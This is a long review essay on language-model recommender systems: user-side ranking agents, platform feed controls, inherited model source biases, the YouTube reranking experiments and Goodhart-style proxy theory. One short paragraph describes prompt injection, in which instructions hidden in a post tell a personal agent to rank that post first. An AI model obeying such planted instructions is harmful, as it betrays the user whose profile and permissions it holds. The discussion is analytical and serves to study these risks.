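Cruz and colleagues start from the idea that people have preferences over the features of items rather than the items themselves, which would explain why text helps so much early on. A five-star rating for a detective novel could reflect the plot, the setting or the narrator, and collaborative filtering needs many more ratings to tell these apart. If a reader writes that they love slow mysteries and can't stand gore, that one sentence applies to thousands of books.

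The feature table also makes Lazar and colleagues' correctable record look more practical. A user could check a short list of traits and correct any that are wrong, but couldn't do this with $a_u$ because its numbers are unlabeled.

The results for the ensembles support the argument less well. Text looks like a workable replacement for behavioural data, but it looks even more useful as a supplement. If text and behaviour together predict better than either alone, a user who forbids logging gives up some accuracy, and a company that competes on accuracy has a reason to collect both.

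The comparison also can't show what a platform would do with the better predictions. A company that wants more clicks could use them too. NetEase's L2Rec, for example, used a language model to process item descriptions and raised click-through without changing the objective. To show that what people say reflects their considered preferences, researchers would need cases where what people say conflicts with what they do. They would also need a later measure, such as whether people regret the time they spent, to decide which was the better guide.

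A typed request also may not be a considered preference. Someone who has just seen an infuriating post may ask the app to hide a whole topic, then miss it a week later. An agent could ask whether they meant the topic or the tone. But Lazar and colleagues concede that no one has yet shown that language models can model one person's values stably over a long period.

Recommender systems are usually justified on the grounds that they estimate people's preferences and satisfy them, which is assumed to make people better off. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that this leaves the field without a coherent normative foundation. If they are right, replacing clicks with written requests won't solve this more basic problem, because the system would still assume that getting what people ask for is the same as benefiting from it.

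Individual requests also do little for the values that clicks can't express. A user who asks for a calmer feed doesn't make the debate calmer for everyone else. Lazar and colleagues suggest that agents could also follow written constraints that protect collective interests. Somebody would have to write those constraints, which might override what the user asked for.

### An agent that reorders the platform's list

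A user's own agent can work without the platform changing its objective, because it can rearrange whatever the platform sends. In *InstructAgent*, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2025) built such an agent, which they first called iAgent and describe as a shield between the user and the recommender.

The agent starts with a ranked list from the platform and a written instruction from the user. One language model works out what background knowledge the instruction requires, and can look things up with outside tools. Another takes this knowledge, the user's history and the item descriptions, and writes out the list in a new order. Language models sometimes invent or drop items, so a checking step compares the two lists and triggers another attempt if their contents differ. This step cut the error rate at least twentyfold.

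A fuller version, Instruct²Agent, also keeps a written profile of the user. To build it, the agent predicts which of two items the user chose, when the other was picked at random. It then receives the answer and any review the user left, and revises the profile. The profile doesn't draw on other users' behaviour, which Xu and colleagues believe protects people whose tastes differ from those of the most active users.

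They tested both versions on records from Amazon, Goodreads and Yelp. Each test list contained the item the user chose next and nine random ones, so a random order would put the chosen item first 10% of the time. The table gives the percentage of lists in which each method put the chosen item first.

| Data | Best competing method | Agent with instruction | Agent with instruction and profile |
|---|---|---|---|
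| Amazon books | 30.70 | 31.89 | 35.11 |
| Amazon films and TV | 34.96 | 38.19 | 46.43 |
| Goodreads | 21.61 | 23.56 | 30.97 |
| Yelp | 33.05 | 37.40 | 39.22 |

Instruct²Agent beat the best competitor by an average of 16.6% across four measures on the four datasets. The gains ranged from about 3%, for how often the right item reached the top three on Yelp, to 43%, for how often it came first on Goodreads. Much of the improvement came from the profile. With the instruction alone, the agent was only slightly ahead of the best competitor on Amazon books.

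These numbers probably overstate what a real user would get. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the instructions instead of users, drawing on reviews that people had left for the items the agent later had to find. To reduce the risk of giving away the answer, Xu and colleagues asked a language model to pick the right item from each instruction and discarded many of the instructions that made this easy. The remaining ones still draw on what someone thought after reading the book or visiting the restaurant, which a person asking for a recommendation doesn't know yet.

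The lists were also easier than a platform's, because nine random books will mostly be a poor fit for any given reader, while a real feed has already selected every candidate for that user. The test of the "shield" has the same weakness. Xu and colleagues simulated advertisements by adding items from another domain, such as films in a list of books, and measured how often the agent filtered them out. The agent scored 77% at the strictest setting on the book data, against 70% for the best competitor. But a film in a list of books is much easier to spot than an advertisement for a book the user might like.

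The definition of the task is even more revealing. Conventional sequential recommendation picks the item $i$ with the highest value of

$$P(\text{next}=i \mid H_u)$$

where "next" is the item the user will interact with next and $H_u$ is their history. Xu and colleagues pick the item with the highest value of

$$P_u(\text{next}=i \mid H_u, R_u, E)$$

where $R_u$ is the user's instructions, $E$ is outside information and the subscript on $P_u$ marks a model specific to that user. They criticize earlier language-model recommenders for keeping "the same optimization objective" as the conventional kind. But their own formula adds information to the right of the bar and leaves the event on the left alone. It still asks what the user will choose next.

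The agent changes who controls the ranking, but the tests measure its success by how much better it predicts behaviour. It can still be useful, because an agent that follows its user's instructions at home has no launch metric that rewards longer sessions, and the user can tell it to put the most tempting post last. The tests don't measure whether it would do this well.

### What the user's agent lacks

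A user's agent also has less data than the platform. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) points out that collaborative filtering relies on patterns across millions of people, which no individual can see. But the user can combine their own records from several services, while each platform has only its own part. The paper argues that a language model's general knowledge partly makes up for the missing data about other people. *AgentRecommender* (2026) likewise builds recommenders on the user's side without additional data.

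Reordering can't recover a post that the platform never sent. The *Alexandria* extension has the same limit. The agents that Lazar and colleagues envision would avoid it by searching blogs, mailing lists and several social networks themselves. But Lazar expects the major platforms to restrict agents that browse on a user's behalf, and so thinks networks built on open protocols are a more promising place to start.

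Software that reads posts is also exposed to a new risk called prompt injection. For example, someone can hide instructions in a post for the agent to rank it first. In 2025 Lazar and colleagues wrote that no current language-model system was immune. X's Phoenix ranker isn't vulnerable to this attack because it never reads the text of posts. A hijacked personal agent could do more damage than a bad ranking, since it would have a detailed model of the user and permission to act for them. Lazar and colleagues call the threat serious, though not clearly worse than the present situation.

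### The controls that platforms offer

Most people will meet this idea as a setting in an app they already use. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that Facebook added a chatbot prompt to its "Your Algorithm" control in October 2026. Users can add or remove topics in the list of interests the system has inferred, or type what they want to see. Facebook says the control covers the main feed and Reels, its short videos, and that the system responds immediately.

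Facebook is also introducing follow-up questions. After someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, the app may ask what they liked or disliked, and they can answer in their own words. This partly supplies the reasons that a tap leaves out, since "Not interested" could be about the topic, the author or the tone.

Instagram's control has the same name. It began with Reels in the United States, where it showed people the interests AI detected and let them confirm, remove or add topics, including custom ones, according to Particle.news' *Meta Introduces Instagram 'Your Algorithm' in U.S. as Facebook Adopts Instagram-Style Redesign*. At the time, Meta was also developing a "Dear Algo" command for Threads.

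The control reached Instagram's main feed in June 2026, but, as Bell (2026) pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, people can't use it to ask for more posts from accounts they follow. This omission is important because "Show me more of the people I chose to follow" is about as clear as a stated preference gets, and understanding it doesn't require a language model. Instagram may have had a design reason to leave it out, but as a result users can choose the topics of recommended posts and not how much of the feed those posts take up.

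Bluesky users can switch between custom feeds, each with its own rule for choosing posts. Switching changes the objective more directly than a typed request does, because it replaces the old ranking entirely. Lazar and colleagues mention these feeds as an exception to the slow progress of middleware (third-party ranking services that sit between a platform and its users). They blame the slow progress on platforms that cite competition and data-protection law as reasons for refusing to share behavioural data.

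On X, users can tap "not interested" on a post, and the predicted chance that they will do so is one of the predictions that lower the post's score. Meta combines users' typed requests with its existing signals, but that description fits several very different designs.

### Where a request can enter the score

Suppose a user types a request $r$, and a language model gives each post $x$ a score $m(x,r)$ between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the request. The company has at least four ways to use the request.

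| Use of the request | Score of a post | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the forecasts | $\sum_j w_j\,p_j(x,r)$ | Predictions of behaviour |
| Filter | $\sum_j w_j\,p_j(x)$, for posts that pass | Which posts compete |
| Added term | $\sum_j w_j\,p_j(x) + \lambda\,m(x,r)$ | What the score rewards |
| Replacement | $m(x,r)$ | The whole scoring rule |

A user might ask for fewer political arguments despite having often tapped on them. Before the request, an argument might score 0.30 and a gardening post 0.12.

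If the request is only an input, the ranker learns from its logs how people behave after writing such requests. Perhaps they tap on arguments slightly less, so the argument's score falls to 0.25. That is still the highest score, so the user sees the argument first even though the system took the request into account.

A filter removes the argument if the classifier labels it political, but leaves an equally nasty row about football. The ranker then orders the remaining posts by predicted engagement, as before. A topic control that works this way gives the user a real veto without changing the ranker's objective.

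Suppose the gardening post fits the request perfectly and the argument doesn't fit it at all. With an added term, the gardening post comes first once $\lambda$ is above 0.18. Below that, adding the term doesn't change the order of the two posts. With a replacement, the gardening post comes first regardless of the user's history.

If a user asks for gardening posts and also taps on them, all four designs can show more gardening, so the control seems to work and nobody can tell from the feed which design the company chose. The designs produce different feeds only when people ask for one thing and tap another. In that case, which motivated the whole argument, an engagement predictor may discount the request because it is a poor predictor of what the user will tap.

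Research systems show these differences. In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026), a language model summarizes the images, audio or video that a user has interacted with into a written profile, which the user can edit. The system then matches the profile to the user representation inside a collaborative-filtering model. The user steers in plain language, but the collaborative-filtering model, which learned from behaviour, scores the items. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) combines written requests with engagement signals, which is closer to the added term.

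Instagram shipped its "See more" term despite a small drop in time spent in the feed. Because the term gives weight to something people explicitly ask for, this is decent evidence that a platform will sometimes accept less engagement of one kind in return for a clearer statement of interest. But the term predicts whether a post will prompt a new request, so a post can score well without satisfying any request the viewer has already made.

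Engagement can also return through the choice of $\lambda$. If a company keeps the value that brings the most return visits, users' requests count only to the extent that they bring people back. Users may still be better off. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that engagement and retention also improved when the company adapted its Reels ranking to user feedback. But when several measures improve together, the result doesn't show which of the improvements the company required.

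Outside researchers could give two accounts the same history of tapping on political arguments, then have one ask for fewer. Both accounts would keep tapping on every argument they saw. If the request's effect faded as the taps built up, the request was probably an input that newer behaviour outweighed. If the effect held for months, the company was more likely using a filter or a separate term. A fixed expiry date would also make the effect fade, so the researchers would need a third account that made the request and then stopped tapping. How long the effect lasts is therefore better evidence about the objective than Facebook's promise of an immediate response.

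*SteerEval* (2026) offers a framework for evaluating how well a written profile steers recommendations. Existing tests of this kind can show whether a system responds to the profile, but not what it is optimizing. To show that, a test also has to include cases where the profile conflicts with the user's behaviour.

A control that overrode engagement completely would still change the feed only for the people who used it. For people who type nothing, the ranker can rely only on their behaviour. Lazar and colleagues note that typically only a small minority of users adopt feed controls. They admit that they have no easy solution to the burden of explaining oneself to an app, beyond interfaces that balance user input with effortless scrolling. Facebook's follow-up questions may reach more people than a settings page because they appear just after someone has reacted to a post.

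## The view that language models shift the goal without anyone choosing it

If a language model scores the posts in a feed, its ratings depend partly on what it learned before the platform used it. A user who never uses the feed's controls may therefore see posts chosen for reasons other than their behaviour. For example, the model might rate news above jokes, or a famous publisher above an obscure one, although nobody at the company asked for either.

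The argument starts from the claim that a pretrained language model regularly picks some kinds of options over others. Researchers call these tendencies preferences, which needn't imply that the model wants anything. When the model scores or reorders posts, its preferences become part of the ranking rule. This changes the effective objective, even though nobody has edited the reward, the scoring weights or the launch metric.

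### How a preference gets into the score

Suppose a company asks a language model to rate how informative each post is, and adds the rating to the engagement score with a weight of $\lambda$. The rating is the quality the company asked about, $q(x)$, plus whatever lean the model brings, $b(x)$. The score becomes

$$\sum_j w_j\,p_j(x) + \lambda\,q(x) + \lambda\,b(x)$$

The company meant to add only the middle term, but doing so also added the last one. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the model overrates news posts by 0.10, every news post's score rises by 0.05. With X's weight of 0.5 for a like, a post's predicted probability of a like would have to rise by ten percentage points to add as much.

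Every predictor makes errors, but ordinary errors push some posts up and others down, so they partly cancel out over a whole feed. The error $b$ is a lean towards news, which pushes in the same direction every time, as a scoring weight does.

The launch test would catch some of these leans. If extra news made people close the app, the A/B test would show it, and engineers would lower $\lambda$ or drop the model. But a lean that doesn't change the number of visits would pass. Many different orderings probably bring in about the same number of visits, and the model's lean can determine which of them people see. The scoring rule has then changed, even though engineers still use the same launch metric.

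### Pretraining, tuning and the prompt

*Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between biases that come from pretraining text and those that come from skewed interaction records or design choices. Separating pretraining from later tuning also helps in working out who chose a preference.

A model learns associations from its pretraining text, including the reputations of newspapers and shops, but how it does so isn't obvious. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) counted how often news outlets appear alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten pretraining collections. The counts didn't explain the models' rankings. Fox News had a high count and a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high ranks.

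Developers then tune the model to follow instructions, reason or refuse certain requests. Khan and colleagues compared two models built on the same base, Llama 3.1 8B. One had ordinary instruction tuning, and the other had learned from the reasoning transcripts of another model, DeepSeek-R1. The two models' source preferences differed markedly, which points to tuning as the cause because the pretraining was the same. Some preferences of this kind are deliberate, but they are the developer's choice rather than the platform's.

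The platform writes the prompt, though its engineers may not know what effect a given wording will have. *Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (2025) compared about 20 wordings for personalized recommendation. On news, a prompt in a style called ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy score from 0.475 to 0.566 but lowered GPT-4o mini's from 0.501 to 0.339, even though the change in wording did not specify a different kind of news.

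A ranker trained from scratch on user behaviour, such as X's Phoenix, has no pretraining on text and no values added by tuning. It can still be biased, for instance towards posts that are already popular, but that bias comes from the platform's logs. Replacing the ranker with a language model may reduce this bias. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that untuned language models often favour popular items less than conventional recommenders do, although *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) found that the bias persists.

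### Reordering YouTube's sidebar

In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do to YouTube's recommendations. They began with the viewing histories of 128 American adults, which the media-monitoring company Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Nielsen's records don't include the recommendations, so an earlier study used automated accounts to watch the same videos in the same order and save the top 30 sidebar recommendations after each one.

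Ghasemian and colleagues divided this material into overlapping sessions of ten watched videos and kept the 9,848 sessions (from 97 people) with enough political or social content. Their main results cover the 5,965 sessions (from 76 people) with right-leaning histories. The data had far fewer left-leaning sessions and little conspiratorial or extremist material from the left.

The researchers had three models reorder the 30 suggestions: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the open-weight Qwen3.8. The models had no extra training for the task and worked from short summaries of the videos. In a plain prompt, the researchers instructed them to rank the suggestions by how well they fitted the user's recent viewing. In a second prompt, they kept that aim but also instructed the models to include a range of legitimate political viewpoints and not to promote conspiratorial or extremist content.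 For comparison, they ranked the videos by the similarity of their embeddings to the viewing history, a method that involves no instructions.

They measured each ranking by

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(r_i < r_j \mid y_i = 1,\ y_j = 0)$$

where $r$ is a video's position in the list and $y$ is 1 if the video has the property in question. This is the chance that a video with the property appears above one without it, so 0.50 means that the ranking neither promotes nor demotes it. "Relevant" in the table refers to the suggestion most similar to what the person actually watched next.

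| Ranking | Relevant | Shares the viewer's political lean | Conspiratorial or extremist |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own order | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Plain prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Plain prompt, Qwen3.8 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Second prompt, GPT-4o-mini | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
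| Second prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Second prompt, Qwen3.8 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.29 |

Under the plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 moved conspiratorial and extremist videos up the list. These videos' share of the top five places, weighted toward higher places, rose from 0.20 in YouTube's order to 0.35 with either model. The changes in AUC had effect sizes (the average change within a session divided by the standard deviation of those changes) of 0.48 and 0.51. For Sol, the effect size was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

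The second prompt lowered the top-five share to between 0.10 and 0.15 on all three models, below YouTube's own level. Compared with the plain prompt, the effect size on AUC was −0.74 for GPT-4o-mini and −1.48 for Qwen3.8. The rankings lost most of their gain in relevance but were still as relevant as YouTube's order, or slightly more so. A few sentences in a prompt therefore changed what the ranking promoted, without retraining.

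Most of the increase in extremist videos under the plain prompt probably comes from the aim of matching someone's recent viewing, which the researchers wrote into the prompt and which YouTube's order doesn't seem to follow. A preference for extremist videos learned in training is an unlikely cause, because the embedding ranking, which follows no instructions, raised these videos more than any of the language models did. A company that switched to matching recent viewing would have chosen a new objective, even if it didn't foresee the result.

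Sol is better evidence for the view. Given the same prompt as the other models, it also promoted videos that shared the viewer's politics, but not the conspiratorial and extremist ones. Nothing in the prompt called for that distinction, so it presumably came from the model. Ghasemian and colleagues suspect built-in guardrails, because Sol refused 590 of 600 requests when another prompt explicitly asked it to favour the viewer's political side, but they can't confirm this from outside. If they're right, a platform that swapped GPT-4o-mini for Sol would acquire a rule against promoting extremism that was chosen by OpenAI rather than the platform.

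Asking a language model to "fit the history" doesn't specify how much topic and politics should each count. One experiment used synthetic viewing histories, each covering one topic from one political extreme, and a prompt that didn't mention politics. The candidate videos covered either the same topic from the opposite side or other topics from the same side. All three models ranked the same-topic videos higher on abortion and immigration, but often favored the same-side videos on elections. For far-right histories, the chance that a video from the viewer's side outranked one from the other side was between 0.59 and 0.66 for the models, compared with 0.40 for the embedding ranking.

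These results depend on imperfect labels. GPT-4o-mini decided which videos were conspiratorial or extremist, and only 62% of the videos it flagged were also labeled that way in the final human judgments. The two human coders agreed only moderately, and a third settled their disagreements. No viewers saw the reordered lists, so the study can't show whether people would have clicked on what the models promoted.

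### Preferences for news, polarizing posts and familiar sources

A prompt that asks for personalization still gives the model an aim. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) included a prompt that gives almost no aim. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 posts at a time from X, Bluesky or Reddit, with no information about the reader or the posts' authors, and asked for the top ten. The prompts had six headings, from a bare "Rank these posts" to requests for engaging, informative or debate-provoking posts.

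A classifier scored how polarizing each post was, from 0 to 1. With the bare heading, the chosen posts scored 0.208 higher than the pool they came from. Only the request for debate raised the score more, by 0.231, while the request for engagement raised it by 0.157. An engineer who leaves out the aim to be neutral could therefore get a more polarizing feed than one who asks for likes and shares.

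Toxicity depended much more on the heading. When the prompt asked for engagement, Claude's picks scored 0.138 higher than the pool on a separate toxicity scale from 0 to 1. When it asked for informative posts, they scored 0.103 lower than the pool. Gemini's picks changed in much the same way, and GPT-4o mini's changed less.

*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment by the same team, identified who gains from these choices. It used 10,000 X posts by 1,000 people who had answered a survey about themselves. When the models were given the bare heading and only the text of the posts, the share of news and social-concern posts was 27.6 percentage points higher among the posts they picked than among those they didn't. Such posts made up 15.3% of what 18- to 24-year-olds wrote and 48.7% of what people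 over 65 wrote. A model that favours news will therefore tend to favour older authors even without information about their age, and people over 65 were over-represented by 3.5 points on average.

The earlier study used language models to infer authors' politics and found left-leaning authors over-represented by about 9 points. With self-reported politics from the survey and a different sample, left-leaning authors gained 3.8 points, right-leaning authors gained 2.6 and centrists lost 4.9. Claims that these models simply favour the left now look too strong.

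The preferences in these experiments are consistent but don't fully determine which posts a model picks. Topic was the strongest predictor in the later study, and it accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the models' selections. A real feed would also be personalized, and neither study included personalization.

Preferences for particular sources can be much stronger. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. They compared results from different websites that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list. Every model favoured some sites and avoided others in all three areas, and all 12 favoured Walmart.

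The researchers then paired items so that one met one fewer requirement than the other, and looked at cases where the model picked only one of them. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the typical model picked the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were swapped, it did so 2% of the time. In a separate shopping test, models picked the same product 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it was shown with a favoured site's name instead of a disfavoured one's.

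A preference for a familiar shop could reflect a sensible guess about details missing from the search result. Song and colleagues found some support for this. When they added the missing price, and made it the same for both products, the preference weakened in all five models they tested, though it usually remained strong. Qwen3.5-27B picked the favoured site's product 96.4% of the time without the price, and only 2.8 percentage points less often with it.

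These preferences may not disappear as models improve, which counts against treating them as ordinary errors. Song and colleagues found stronger source preferences in newer models within the Qwen and Llama families, and Khan and colleagues found stronger ones in larger models.

Asking a model to be neutral doesn't help much either. Khan and colleagues gave models three articles on each of 3,855 news events, one each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Song and colleagues told models that a shop's web address had nothing to do with its prices, which also changed almost nothing. But telling them that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points. Ghasemian and colleagues' second prompt also named what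 the model should demote. Engineers can apparently counter a preference they know about, but they can't remove unknown ones with a general request for fairness.

Language models also seem to favour text written by language models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses an earlier experiment in which five models and a group of people chose between product descriptions. The models picked descriptions written by GPT-4 between 77% and 95% of the time, while people picked them 36% of the time. The reanalysis found no reliable sign that models favour their own writing over that of other models. (The paper's author discloses that they sell measurements of how AI systems describe brands.) If the finding carries over from product descriptions to posts, a feed that scored posts with such a model would reward people for writing with a chatbot, even when readers liked the posts less.

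### Whether training on engagement removes them

Most of these experiments used models as their developers released them, but a platform would often train the model further on its own engagement logs. Defenders of the stronger-optimization view can reply that enough of this training would remove any tendencies the model had at release.

Song and colleagues provide the best evidence for this reply. They took three small models that favoured Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress and trained them on 5,000 pairs of products to choose the one that better met a request. The versions differed only in how often the better product carried Amazon's name. They then tested the models on pairs of equally good products.

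| Training | How often the models then picked Amazon |
|---|---|
| None | 53.7–62.7% |
| Amazon's product better in 50% of pairs | 49.7–51.9% |
| Amazon's product better in 80% of pairs | 78.0–82.5% |
| Amazon's product better in 20% of pairs | 17.7–25.3% |

Balanced training almost eliminated the preference, but skewed training created a much bigger one, even though the correct answer always depended on the product, not the shop. Song and colleagues found the same pattern with invented shop names, which couldn't have been in the models' earlier training data.

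A platform's logs resemble the skewed training data more than the balanced data. Large accounts collect more likes partly because the platform already shows them to more people. Training on such logs would probably replace the model's inherited preferences with a preference for whatever did well before, which a conventional engagement ranker already has. That would support the view that language models only strengthen engagement optimization, but it wouldn't make the ranking neutral.

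Other evidence suggests that training on user interactions does not fully remove a language model's earlier tendencies. *Item-side Fairness of Large Language Model-based Recommendation System* (2024) found that a model trained on this data still favoured certain genres, such as crime, and linked this to associations within the model. *Does LLM Focus on the Right Words?* (2025) found that models trained this way still relied too much on the wording of the task description, which skewed their recommendations towards items with related wording. Both studies used far less data than a large platform has.

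*PLUM* (2025) comes closer to industrial practice. It adapts language models into generative recommenders, which produce the next item's identifier the way a language model produces the next word. The researchers compared models that started from a pretrained language model with models that started from random weights. Without extra pretraining for recommendation, the model's ten retrieved items included the right one 23% of the time with the pretrained start and 19% with the random one. With the extra pretraining, the rates were 28% and 27%. The accuracy advantage nearly disappeared, and preferences inherited from the language model might fade in the same way. But two equally accurate models can still recommend different items when they're wrong, or when several items would suit the user equally well.

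None of the evidence for inherited preferences comes from a live feed. Pagan and colleagues used fixed pools of posts, Ghasemian and colleagues reordered old recommendations, and Song and colleagues used real web searches but no real customers. The live tests of NetEase's L2Rec and Meta's NEXT involved real users, but the published results don't show which topics, sources or writing styles became more visible. A platform could find out by running PLUM's comparison on live traffic, with the same logs and scoring weights for both versions, and counting how often each version shows them.

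## Whether better prediction changes outcomes when the goal stays the same

Suppose a platform trains away every preference its language model started with and keeps the old training labels, scoring weights and launch metric. The objective is then the same at every level, and the new ranker differs from the old one only in predicting engagement more accurately. Users will still see different posts, which could leave them better or worse off.

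### Picking one post out of 100

A small model makes this precise. A system forecasts the engagement of 100 posts and shows the user the post with the highest forecast. Each post also has some value to the user, meaning how glad they would be, on reflection, to have seen it. To keep the arithmetic simple, let forecasts, engagement and value all follow normal distributions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

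$$Y = pZ + \sqrt{1-p^2}\,\varepsilon, \qquad V = rY + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\eta$$

where $Z$ is the forecast, $Y$ is engagement, $V$ is value, and $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent noise. The number $p$ is the correlation between forecasts and engagement (one number for the whole ranker, unlike the probabilities $p_j$), and $r$ is the correlation between engagement and value.

The highest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average. The chosen post therefore has an expected engagement of about $2.5p$ and an expected value of about $2.5pr$. A post picked at random would average 0 on both.

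| Accuracy of forecasts | Expected engagement | Expected value if $r = 0.3$ | Expected value if $r = -0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.5$ | 1.25 | 0.38 | −0.25 |
| $p = 0.6$ | 1.50 | 0.45 | −0.30 |

The better ranker raises engagement by a fifth. If people tend to value what they engage with, they also get a fifth more value, but if they tend to regret it, the harm grows by a fifth. An A/B test that measured only engagement would show the same result in both cases.

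The correlation $r$ can also differ between parts of a feed. Suppose $r$ is 0.3 for most posts but −0.2 for political ones, and that one choice in five is between political posts. When $p$ goes from 0.5 to 0.6, average value rises from 0.25 to 0.30, so a survey of the whole feed would show an improvement even though the political posts had got worse.

Searching more posts increases engagement much as better prediction does. The highest of 1,000 draws averages about 3.2, so a retrieval system that gives the ranker ten times as many equally promising posts adds about as much engagement as raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.65.

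All this assumes that forecasts are related to value only through engagement, which is probably the least realistic part of the model. Without that assumption, the correlation between forecast and value is

$$pr + c\sqrt{(1-p^2)(1-r^2)}$$

where $c$ is the correlation between forecast and value among posts that get the same engagement. It would be negative if outrage were easier to foresee than gratitude, because the posts with the highest forecasts would then be mostly the infuriating ones. With $p=0.6$, $r=0.3$ and $c=-0.3$, the chosen post has an expected value of −0.12, even though people generally value what they engage with. If the new model is instead good at spotting unusual interests, $c$ could be positive and users could gain more than the table suggests. So it matters which kinds of engagement a model has learned to predict, as well as how accurate it is overall.

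### Why the relation may fail at the top

In the selection model, value changes in proportion to engagement, however high engagement goes, but the real relationship may not be linear. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure tends to become a worse guide to what people care about once they optimize for it, and several theorists have worked out when this happens.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from $M = G + \xi$, where $M$ is the measure, $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, it causes only a very mild problem. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge discrepancies are more common than hugely valuable items, $M$ and $G$ are negatively correlated among the items with the highest $M$. Most videos might get roughly as many clicks as they merit,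 for example, while a few with misleading thumbnails get fifty times as many. An excellent click predictor will find those few videos, most of which a crude one would miss.

The harm also depends on whether the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is independent of the goal. If it is, the top item's expected value falls back towards the average, so optimization does no better or worse than picking at random. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption. In its heavy-tailed case, where the goal can't go below zero, the expected value of the top items falls to zero. In its normally distributed case, the expected value rises without limit, even though the correlation between measure and goal among the top items falls to zero. A weak correlation at the top of a feed therefore doesn't prove that stronger optimization has stopped helping. *Take Goodhart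 Seriously* (2025) describes a range of results from useful optimization to useless to actively harmful.

It isn't obvious where feeds fall in this range. One viewer can like a post only once, so a weighted sum of that viewer's like, reply and share probabilities is bounded, but watch time has a longer tail.

A different kind of failure comes from what the score leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system whose objective includes only some of the attributes people care about. Because resources are limited, increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. In the paper's example of a content recommender, the attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The designers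 can measure revenue and engagement quality, so they tell the system to increase those.

Some made-up starting values show what happens. Suppose the feed begins with little revenue or engagement quality and plenty of diversity and well-being.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
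| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level. Someone who checked the system midway would have good evidence that optimizing the proxy helps people.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens with every incomplete proxy, and that the eventual loss can be arbitrarily large, if certain conditions hold. Utility and resource use must both increase with every attribute. For any level of utility $u$, the set of feasible states at least as good as $u$ must be compact, which loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. The system must also keep increasing the proxy score until it reaches the maximum, or forever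 if there is no maximum.

Feeds meet some of these conditions better than others. Attention is certainly limited, but users can close the app, which limits some of the damage (though not damage to public debate, which also affects people who have left the app). The theorem also describes only the limit of optimization, so we can't use it to determine whether optimizing a particular feed further would still help users. Better prediction may well find posts that are both more engaging and better for the user, until such posts run out.

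The more practical part of the paper is about changing the proxy along the way. It defines the sensitivity of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the amount of the attribute, $U$ is utility and $C$ is the use of resources. This is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on the attribute. At the start of the example, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers chose the right proxy. Midway, all four are equal, and pushing the same proxy further does harm. People can keep improving things by repeatedly switching the proxy to the most sensitive attributes, provided that the system doesn't waste resources and doesn't move too far between revisions. A stronger ranker moves further in the same time. A company that installs one and revises its weights no more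 often than before may lose this guarantee, even though it has left the objective alone. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) accordingly groups the paper with proposals to limit how hard a system optimizes a misspecified objective.

A proxy can also go wrong by giving a small reward for a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can pass through an unpleasant state, with reward −1, to reach a goal with a large reward $M$. After reaching the goal, it spends a very long time in an ordinary state with reward 0. If the proxy gives a reward of $M/20$ for being in the unpleasant state, the agent maximizes the proxy reward by staying there forever, and its true reward is −1 at every step. Time spent in an app is often a means of this kind, since people scroll to find something.

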